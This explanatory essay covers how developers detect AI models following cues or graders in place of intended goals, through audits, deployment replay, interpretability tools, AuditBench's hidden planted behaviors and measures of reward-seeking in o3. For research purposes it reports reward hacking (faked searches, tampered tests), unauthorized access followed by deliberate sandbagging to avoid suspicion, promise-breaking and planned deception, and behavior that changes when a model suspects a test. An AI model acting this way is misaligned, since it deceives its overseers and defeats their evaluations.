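OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in the release process. The user trial was poorly suited to finding the problem because it measured approval. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and such ratings can favor agreeable answers. A model that had learned to please people in training would also do well in the trial. A conflict test would need users with mistaken beliefs or bad plans, and someone other than those users to judge the answers. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. No drop in a test score revealed the later goblin habit of OpenAI's models, either.

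Anthropic reports its pre-release tests in documents called system cards. The alignment assessment in one of these cards draws on reports from pilot users, monitoring of the company's own use, a review of training data, and an automated behavioral audit. In the audit, an investigator model plays the user and simulates tool results, and a second model scores the tested model's behavior. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, the audit consists of 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scores roughly 30 kinds of behavior. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on this audit than a Claude Opus model for overall misaligned behavior.

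A score for a behavior such as misleading users can reveal a problem without identifying the feature that triggers it. The investigator can rewind a conversation and try a different turn, so once it had found something suspicious, it could in principle change one feature and compare the results. But the scenarios cover only situations that their writers imagined, and the tested model may recognize them as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's measure, this recognition influenced a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts.

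OpenAI has tried to rely less on test writers' imagination by replaying real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and graders count the known kinds. Test writers don't have to guess a cue in advance, because real conversations already contain many conflicts between cue and goal that they would not think of.

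The main evidence that simulating deployment can find something new is "calculator hacking," a form of reward hacking that appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says at one point that the method surfaced this behavior before release. The paper by Williams and colleagues says only that the audit would have surfaced it. The researchers ran that test afterward, on a behavior they already knew about.

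The researchers also checked whether they had missed any new misbehavior in GPT-5.4 by auditing about 700,000 replies from after its release, and found none. They assumed that the audit would notice any misbehavior that appeared at least ten times. A behavior with a true rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times only 0.5% of the time. If there were up to ten new kinds of misbehavior at least this common, the chance of missing any of them would be at most 5%. This bound depends on the assumed sensitivity of the audit, and the only positive test of that sensitivity is that the audit caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

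Williams and colleagues also used replay to predict how often known misbehaviors would occur. They compared it with OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts, for kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. But over all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, replay's estimates of the actual rates were no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. For calculator hacking, replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

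Replay samples conflicts at their natural frequency, so it is good for estimating how often users will meet an error but inefficient for finding rare errors. OpenAI says replay can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A developer who already suspects a rare cue will learn more from 300 cases built to test it than from a million replayed ones.

### When no available case separates the cue from the goal

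If the cue and the goal call for the same behavior in every case that testers can build, a model that follows the cue passes the same tests as a model that pursues the goal. Suppose a developer considers the two explanations equally likely. After a thousand correct answers on such tests, they are still equally likely, because every answer fits both. A single case in which the cue and the goal call for different behavior can be far more informative. If a model pursuing the goal would get that case right 98% of the time and a model following the cue 2% of the time, one correct answer shifts the odds from even to 49 to 1 in favor of the goal.

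Cases where the cue and the goal conflict are sometimes hard to obtain in practice. A hospital may have few X-rays of collapsed lungs from before treatment, and a test of an AI agent may require a situation too dangerous to create. Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they want to forecast. For coding agents, they had another language model simulate the results of the agent's commands. At first, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original session, the matching code, a database of past results and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. Good simulation can therefore make it possible to test some conflict cases that would otherwise be too risky.

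Behavioral tests can't expose the cue when testers can't tell which behavior is right. Suppose the goal is a correct answer and the cue is persuasiveness. Testers who are persuaded by wrong answers will pass a model that gives them. They can catch some of these models by asking questions whose answers they know. But a model that passes may still follow persuasiveness where nobody can check, because a model that gives correct answers when testers can check and persuasive ones otherwise would get the same scores as one that is always correct.

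## Can inspection of the model's internals expose the cue?

When no available case separates the cue from the goal, a developer may still learn something about which one the model follows by looking inside it. One approach maps which parts of an input drove a decision. Others read a chosen feature from the model's internal activity, break that activity into features that the developer can switch off, or trace a behavior back to training examples. How much these methods help depends largely on whether the developer already suspects the cue.

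### Maps of what drove a decision

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers that both recognized horses well, a neural network and an older type of model. For each picture, they worked backward through the classifier to divide its output score among the pixels, which produced a heatmap. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed these tags among the dataset's 9,963 pictures.

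The researchers then edited the pictures and confirmed that the older model relied on the tag, as the heatmap had suggested. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older model's decision but barely affected the network's. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model changed its answer from "car" to "horse."

Finding the tag didn't require suspecting it beforehand, but someone had to look at the right heatmap and recognize that a tag has nothing to do with horses. To reduce this work, Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar heatmaps automatically. From the groups, they discovered that the neural network recognized some airplanes by the padding added to make each picture square, which was mostly plain blue in airplane pictures. They had missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by hand.

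### Can maps reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

When researchers plant a cue themselves, they can check a map against a known answer. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images switched the model's answer to the class associated with the cue more than 85% of the time. In a normal model, this happened less than 10% of the time.

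The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the cue. On their scale, a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. With hand X-rays, four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on models that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 on models that ignored it. With dog photographs, the corresponding ranges were 0.71 to 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.81, respectively. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the model used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

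An investigator who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps would not reveal the problem in this case, but their measurements only partly support this. On untagged images, three of the four methods gave clearly different heatmaps for affected and normal models. But a real investigator has no normal copy to compare against, and the difference wouldn't identify the tag.

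In a more direct experiment, they asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives median ratings for a classifier that relied on a planted cue.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
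| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who knew about the cue and saw concept scores rejected the classifier. The heatmaps may have helped a little, since participants who saw them without knowing about the cue gave a normal classifier a 4. The influential examples seem only to have made people more cautious, because the normal classifier also got a 3.

Later work is more mixed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a common way to score explanation methods when the cue is unknown, and concluded that some of them may work. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a test in which every training picture of a car had a small white square in the top left corner, and no picture of a cat did. Two kinds of map peaked in that corner on 96% and 100% of pictures with the square, and on 56% and 92% of pictures without it. A map can therefore reveal a cue that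 isn't in the picture, but this case was easy because the square was always in the same place and, with only two classes, an empty corner was evidence of a cat.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the automatic grouping of heatmaps on harder cases. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, with as few as ten in a group where the cue and the label conflicted. When the cue was the brightness of a plain background, the method recovered the groups almost perfectly. When it was the opacity of a watermark, only 20% of the images in one of the small groups belonged there. When it was gender, in photographs labeled by hair color, the method produced no usable groups. Fully automatic grouping almost never succeeded, so even in the successful cases the researchers had to outline the groups on a plot by hand.

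In some of these failures, the method found features that nobody had planted. It grouped the hair photographs by background color, and a set of hospital tissue images by a black bar that covered part of some pictures. Both features seem to have correlated with the label by chance. Delzer and Bender had no labels for these features, so they could not check how much the classifiers relied on them.

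Investigators usually inspect heatmaps by eye, one image at a time, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out. That paper and *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) measure patterns across whole datasets, but both start from an attribute the investigator has already named.

### Probes for a named feature

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a feature from a network's internal activity. To build one for hospital tags, an investigator collects images with and without a tag and finds a direction in the activity that separates them. Finding this direction shows only that the network encodes the tag, while the concept scores in Adebayo and colleagues' study measure how much the network's answer changes as its activity moves in that direction.

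These scores revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but they missed the blur even when the researchers tested for it. When the researchers left the planted cue off the list of concepts, the scores for the other concepts looked much the same in affected and normal models. So an investigator must suspect a cue before a probe can find it, and this also applies to probes that monitor a model for thoughts about grading.

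An investigator who doesn't know what the cue is could instead measure whether a model has stopped using the features it should use. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a shortcut in 0% to 100% of the relevant training images and tested whether concept scores fell as the model relied less on real concepts. Scores from its own method did so on both datasets, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82, but scores from three variants of another method did not do so consistently. A low score for every expected concept could warn the investigator, if they know what a normal score looks like.

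### Inside the network that ran to the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, but it often ran to the upper right corner, where the cheese had been in training. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one such agent's network, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at that corner.

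The first step was to observe the mouse in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, such as the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. For paths of the same length, the mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line. It seemed to be pursuing both targets, with the maze's layout determining which one it reached.

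About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. By looking at them, the researchers found 11 whose high values tracked the cheese's position in the maze. They then replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and 40% of the time when it was in a different place. So the channels affect behavior mainly by encoding the cheese's position.

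The researchers could also insert a false cheese position. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the mouse's usual route to the corner. To compare edits, Mini and colleagues took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step toward the chosen square. In mazes 13 squares wide, this score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track it.

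In a broader edit, the researchers recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from its activity while the mouse ran. The mouse headed for the cheese much less often, as if it could not see it. They made a similar edit for the corner. Adding it drew the mouse toward the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. To repair the agent, a developer would need to make it respond less to the corner and more to the cheese, and these edits did the opposite.

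*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* came closer to locating the error by comparing mazes that differed by a single wall. In mazes like those in training, a high value in one late channel almost always meant that the cheese lay upward. In other mazes, it often meant only that the corner lay upward, but the mouse went up anyway. With the channel switched off, the mouse found the cheese in 52% of 1,000 mazes, up from 40%. The cheese was in the bottom right corner in all of them, so going up seldom helped. The edit therefore shows what the channel does but isn't a general repair.

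Other agents may lack such convenient channels. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extended this work to an agent with several targets and found no channel that specialized in any one of them.

### Switching off features in reward models

Networks often spread a feature over many channels. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that represents the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, ideally ones that people can recognize. An investigator can switch off one of these features and see what changes. The investigator doesn't have to name a cue before computing the features, but does have to pick it out of a long list afterward.

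SteerRM uses such features to make reward models less dependent on style without retraining them. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that SteerRM raised one model's accuracy by 10.3 points on pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but lowered it by 5.5 points on pairs where the better answer did. SteerRM's largest published gain, 13.2 points, came from features that its developers chose using samples from the test benchmark.

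*BiasReducer* names its attributes in advance and trains one feature to follow each of them, such as length. It then edits only the last step of the reward model, which computes the score as a weighted sum of the internal activity. If w is the list of weights and C is the direction in which activity varies with length, the edited weights are

w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C,

where λ sets the strength of the edit. With λ = 1, the score no longer changes at all in the direction C.

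The strength λ matters because length and quality often go together. Suppose the activity has two components, correctness and length, with weights (3, 1), and longer answers are usually more correct, so that C is (1, 1). With λ = 1, the weights become (1, −1), so the model penalizes length and gives correctness a third of its original weight. With λ = ½, they become (2, 0), which removes the reward for length and keeps two thirds of the weight on correctness. *BiasReducer* chooses the strength that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on held-out pairs by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it selects the attributes that most affect the scores there.

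Combining several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where style favors the worse answer. Accuracy also rose by 18.0 points on a benchmark of human votes that conflict with style, and by 6.9 points on a third benchmark. On the human-vote benchmark, one model rose from 20% to 56%, but another rose only from 23% to 40%, still worse than guessing. Chatbots trained with an edited reward model were less wordy and less sycophantic, and another language model rated their answers about as good as before.

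All three benchmarks focus on biases, so a correction that went too far could also score well on them. The limit on lost accuracy guards against this, but only for answers like those in the held-out pairs.

### Tracing a bias to training examples

Some methods estimate how a model would have behaved if a training example had been given more or less weight. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in training pictures of dogs and then added it to test pictures of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the network more often misclassified these ships as dogs, and maps of the influential training pictures increasingly highlighted the patch. The researchers knew what to look for because they had made the patched ships. An investigator could start from any puzzling mistake without guessing its cause, but would first need to find one.

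Wang and colleagues applied the idea to a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2. In open preference datasets, raters chose the longer answer only 56% to 63% of the time, but reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong preference. To find the training pairs responsible, the researchers sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model. If the versions that fit a certain pair better tend to do worse on a benchmark, giving that pair more weight should also make the benchmark result worse. In symbols, the effect of a pair on the benchmark loss is

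−Cov(benchmark loss, loss on the pair − average training loss),

where Cov is the covariance across the sampled versions. The researchers then calculated weights for all the pairs that should make the model worse when style helps and better when style misleads, and retrained it.

| Training | Style favors the better answer | Styles match | Style favors the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
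| New weights, three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| New weights, fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% |

With three targets, the difference between the first and last columns shrank from 45 points to 17. About half of that reduction came from the model doing worse when style was helpful. Accuracy hardly changed when the answers matched in style, so the new model was less influenced by style but no better at judging content.

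The three-target version also became much worse at scoring answers to safety questions that a chatbot should answer. Because each weight belonged to a specific training pair, the researchers could trace most of this loss to a small class of pairs, which they confirmed with a further experiment. The fifteen-target version, which treats each category of question separately, raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points but lost 4.3 points on a second benchmark, where the three-target version lost 1.4.

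The same weights also reduced the bias in a smaller and a larger Gemma model, which suggests that they capture something about the data and not just one network. Investigators can use the method without knowing which training pairs are at fault, but they need a benchmark that measures the bias, and someone must already have suspected the cue to build one.

### AuditBench

The task is harder for an investigator who suspects nothing in particular. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 language models built to test how well different tools help such an investigator. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, or subtly favoring Russia's interests.

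The researchers planted each behavior in four models based on Llama 3.3 70B, using example conversations for two and 40,000 invented documents describing the behavior for the other two. They then trained the models not to confess. One method had the models imitate answers with the confessions edited out, and a stronger one also penalized the original confessions.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the planted behavior, and the run succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The agent did 16 runs per model with each tool.

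| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Answering from a forced opening, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

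With the three best tools, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts, and the agent sees all the results. These tools don't use the model's internal activity. Five others do: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, early predictions read from a middle layer, and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe another model's activity in words. On models trained on documents with the milder method against confessing, these five raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same method. With the stronger method, they lowered success by 3.5 points on models trained on documents and by 3.8 points on models trained on conversations.

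How the researchers planted the behavior mattered at least as much as which tool was used. Average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, trained on documents with the milder method, and 22.2% on the hardest, trained on conversations with the stronger one. In the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. The best tool, continuing raw text, led because it succeeded over 80% of the time on models trained on documents. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on the rest.

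Sparse features did help in some cases. In one of the models trained on documents, the agent found the model's skepticism toward AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse features, which pointed it toward AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two tools with generated prompts.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without the agent, either by giving their output directly to a language model and asking for guesses, or by checking how much of the output was strong evidence. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent, for three reasons. Sometimes the agent barely used the tool. It never tried the simple text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted the agent with false leads. For example, models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they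 didn't have. Sometimes the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, as with a model that cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The sparse features were related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

### Do planted behaviors resemble cues learned by accident?

In some ways, planted behaviors should be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal activity, while a behavior that emerges gradually may be more diffuse. The documents also describe the behavior in words that a model can repeat. A model that learns to favor long answers from ordinary comparisons usually has no such description to learn from. The models trained on conversations are therefore the better comparison,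 and internal tools helped least with those.

In one way, planted behaviors are harder to find than accidental ones, because the researchers trained the models to hide them. A model that accidentally learned to follow a cue has no such training, so it may reveal the cue under simple questioning if it can describe it.

The planted behavior most like following a cue is giving only positive feedback to users who say they are Anthropic researchers. No internal tool helped the agent find it. When the agent had the model write users' messages from many generated prompts, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed what triggers the behavior. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two models with the milder training against confessing, and in 14 of 16 on the other. An accidental cue might also appear in messages the model writes as a user if it was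 common in the training conversations.

The project also produced an unplanned behavior by accident. A bug put a user's message where the assistant's answer belonged in about 11% of the training pairs for the stronger method, and some models began adding invented user messages to their answers. The researchers noticed this when a language model scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for behavior that nobody had planted and found invented user messages in a fifth of them. After they corrected the data and retrained, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6% of responses. They were able to find the fault from the models' output alone because it showed up in ordinary conversations.

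## Can the grader itself become the cue?

The coin in CoinRun was a cue in one game. A language model trains on a huge variety of tasks, but success in all of them means producing what the *grader* rewards. A grader is whatever scores the output, such as a reward model or an automatic test of a program. If a model can form an idea of its grader and guess what the grader will check, it may learn to satisfy those checks instead of learning what the designers wanted, because doing so works on every training task.

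Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this *reward-seeking*, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. Earning a high reward doesn't make a model a reward-seeker, since the CoinRun agent did that without any notion of a grader. Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking, because a model that always skips difficult software tests may just have a narrow habit, and a reward-seeker can behave very well if it believes its grader rewards that. The definition covers models that pursue approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification.

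In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

### Models that reason about their graders

Reasoning models sometimes write about grading before they answer. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. This part was reinforcement learning (training by reward) meant to improve the model's abilities, and it came before any safety training. Over its course, on tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. None of the training tasks were tests of this kind.

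Reasoning about scoring or oversight more generally, called *metagaming*, also increased on tests of ability. In one test, the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there.

A model's reasoning about graders is a poor guide to what it will do. In one test, the model has to fill in a private survey and then give a safety board a copy of its answers. During training, the model reasoned more about oversight and reward, but it misbehaved in about the same share of samples at the end as at the start. According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, models often find some interpretation in which the misbehavior is what the developers really wanted. A model may also reason about graders without writing that reasoning down. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable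 models it has tested at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

Anthropic used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short descriptions to look for unwritten reasoning about graders in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. The tool can produce false descriptions, so the researchers compared its results with those from probes, which broadly agreed. Most of the descriptions only mentioned that a grader existed, but some suggested that the model was considering how the grader would interpret its actions. Both kinds became more common during training, mainly in programming tasks that Anthropic had judged especially easy to exploit.

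The researchers then suppressed the internal activity associated with graders. The model did less of three things that graders seemed to encourage, such as declaring that it had followed the user's instructions, and it earned less reward. This shows that awareness of the grader influenced the model's behavior, though mostly how it presented its work. The activity was much weaker in transcripts of real use inside the company, so some habits rewarded in training may not carry over to real use. Anthropic did not consider the results a cause for concern about the model's alignment. The version it analyzed was somewhat different from the one it released.

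Højmark and colleagues cite a more serious case from an Anthropic report. Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorized access to the correct answers to a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." The model was clearly acting on a belief about being checked, but a single case can't show how much such beliefs influence a model's behavior in general.

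### Why not tell the model what the grader wants?

A reward-seeker should change its behavior when its beliefs about the grader change. The simplest way to test this is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, which Højmark and colleagues tried first. They asked models for short Python programs and stated that the grader preferred one coding style while the user, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. Then they swapped the preferences. One choice was between two equally correct ways to build a list: a compact expression called a comprehension, or a longer loop.

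The method worked when the prompt also ordered the model to please one party above all others, since the model's style then followed that party's preference. It also showed that two *checkpoints* of o3, copies saved at different points in training, both leaned toward the grader, but it didn't establish which leaned more. With the preferences in the user's message, the late checkpoint had the larger gap when the grader opposed the user (69 points, versus 56 for the early checkpoint) but not when the grader opposed OpenAI's leadership (48 versus 50). With the preferences in other parts of the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

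GPT-5.5's results could reverse when the researchers added a short line that tends to make models think about being tested. With the preferences in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favored the grader by 19 points in one comparison and 40 in the other. With the line added, these margins became −9 and −5. In one sample, GPT-5.5 wrote, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?" A model that suspects a test may do what it thinks the testers want. A model may also disbelieve an odd claim in a prompt.

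Højmark and colleagues also reject this method because it didn't show the increase in reward-seeking over training that they expected. That is a weak reason, because they wanted to find out whether reward-seeking increases. The reversal in GPT-5.5 is a better reason to reject the method.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Their alternative is to change what the model believes before the test by training it on invented documents. For each claim, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including style guides, meeting transcripts and news articles, all set in a world where the claim is true. In one, an engineer reviewing code on video explains that OpenAI's graders reward comprehensions. The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never how an AI system responds, so the model can't just imitate an example.

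If a model learned only that the grader likes comprehensions and then started using them, the result would be ambiguous. The model might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like comprehensions too. A model made a similar inference in early trials. It had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership, and when it learned of a fictional European law requiring comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership would want to comply and used them.

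The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model, each with a pair of opposed beliefs. In the first copy, the grader prefers a feature f and the other party prefers its opposite. In the second, the preferences are the other way around. The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = (rate of f in the first copy) − (rate of f in the second copy).

Suppose a model ordinarily uses comprehensions 70% of the time. If the documents have no effect, both copies keep that rate and the gap is zero. If the model follows the grader, the rates might be 90% and 30%, a gap of 60 points. If it follows the user instead, they might be 30% and 90%, a gap of −60. Subtracting the rates cancels out both the model's ordinary habit and any general effect of reading about comprehensions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary, gives removing that general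 effect as another reason for the two-copy design.

A rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further, so for most comparisons the researchers converted each rate p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is the same size as a rise from 90% to about 93%, because both multiply the odds by 1.5.

### What happened to o3 during training?

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the same stretch of o3's training. They used three choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and European law, which they included because the model was unlikely to care about it. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint. The average gap in favor of the grader across 14 programming tests grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever party it was set against. Gaps between the other parties changed much less.

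Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In the test, the model can finish a programming task only with a tool that requires permission. To get permission, it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. The table gives the share of about 300 samples in which the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
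|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high in the first copy as in the second for the late checkpoint, and about twice as high for the early one. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before it was trained on the documents as it did after they led it to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task, so it had not learned the behavior from them. A copy trained to believe that the grader rewarded honesty behaved differently. The leadership in that copy wanted the task finished at all costs, so the model was again siding with the grader, although it would have looked trustworthy in an ordinary honesty test.

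### Does the gap measure reward-seeking?

Nobody knows how reward-seeking o3 is, so the researchers checked the method on models with better-understood aims. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favored the party that the copy was trained to please. But on three other tests, the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader over them.

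The original gpt-oss-120b leaned toward the grader, and training it to please users moved the gap toward users on all four tests. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in one model than at measuring a model's absolute level of reward-seeking.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models for a more independent check. It had trained both to reward-hack on programming tasks, and they had learned to alter the tests that scored their work. The table shows the average gap in favor of the grader for comprehensions on short Python tasks.

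| Model | Original | After training to reward-hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the larger gaps suggest that these models had learned something broader than that trick. Redwood's impression was that gpt-oss-120b had learned reward hacking more strongly, which fits the difference between the two models. But the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, so they may have little effect on Kimi K2.5, which another company made. The check is also indirect, because a model can learn to reward-hack without becoming a reward-seeker.

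The 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b show that leaning toward the grader isn't confined to unfinished checkpoints, since that model had been released to the public.

### Other explanations for the rise

The instilled beliefs are false and often strange, so a model might recognize them as fake. All the o3 checkpoints answered direct questions about the documents accurately. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 samples from all the models for signs that one suspected the information was fake. They found one such sample, from a reward-hacking model that wondered whether the information was a "red herring." Such a search can't detect doubts that a model doesn't write down. The late checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the difference was similar for every party, so selective disbelief probably doesn't explain the rise.

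A stronger objection is that the late checkpoint may just recall the documents more often. On the ten tests added to the original four, among the samples with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned the documents' content rose from about 1% to 11%. The gap still grew when the researchers compared samples with reasoning of similar length. It also grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each party opposing the grader, when they kept only samples in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. But on those ten tests, this second control kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples, so it is less convincing than the probability suggests.

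When the o3 checkpoints mentioned the documents in the original tests, they almost always mentioned the grader's preference and rarely the other party's. A model may therefore follow the grader because it considers only the grader's preference, without deciding to override anyone else's. That still counts as reward-seeking under the definition, but it is less troubling than knowingly overriding the developer. In at least one sample of the promise test, the model did so knowingly. It recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run software tests, and planned what it called "explicit deception."

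The documents could also make a behavior more salient regardless of what the grader wants. This evidently happened, since both sets of honesty documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before. Comparing the copies removes any effect that is equal in both. The researchers matched the two parties' documents in number and total length and gave them similar structures and tones. One party's documents may still be more persuasive, which would bias the size of a gap but would not by itself explain why the gap grows, because every checkpoint trained on the same documents.

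One possible explanation, still largely untested, is that the idea of a grader is more salient to the late checkpoint whenever it writes code, because that checkpoint is a better programmer and grading is closer to programming than company leadership is. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they have not run that experiment. The gap also grew on tests that place the programming in an ethical dilemma, which counts somewhat against this explanation, although those tests involve writing code too.

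Results varied considerably between tests. On the ten added tests, the probability that the gap had grown was above 95% in 20 of the 30 comparisons involving the grader. But on one of the original four, a programming task combined with a moral dilemma, the probability was only 17% when the grader opposed users, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why.

These probabilities account for chance in the test samples but not in training, since the researchers trained each copy only once. When they repeated one training run five times on a smaller model, the final results differed by at most 4 points. That is reassuring, though the five runs shared over 80% of their documents and used an earlier version of the method.

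All the evidence of a rise comes from a single training run of one model, without safety training. It is good evidence that this kind of training can make a model more responsive to its grader, but it can't show how responsive the released o3 was, or whether newer models have changed in the same way. The researchers also had to adjust the method extensively before it gave reliable results. If the method found no gap in a new model, they couldn't easily tell whether that was because the model wasn't a reward-seeker or because the documents hadn't worked.

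### Why conflict cases may not cure a reward-seeker

Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels helped because going right no longer always earned the reward. This fix is much harder to apply when the cue is the grader's judgment, because that judgment also determines the reward. A model that correctly predicts the judgment earns full reward on every case a developer adds.

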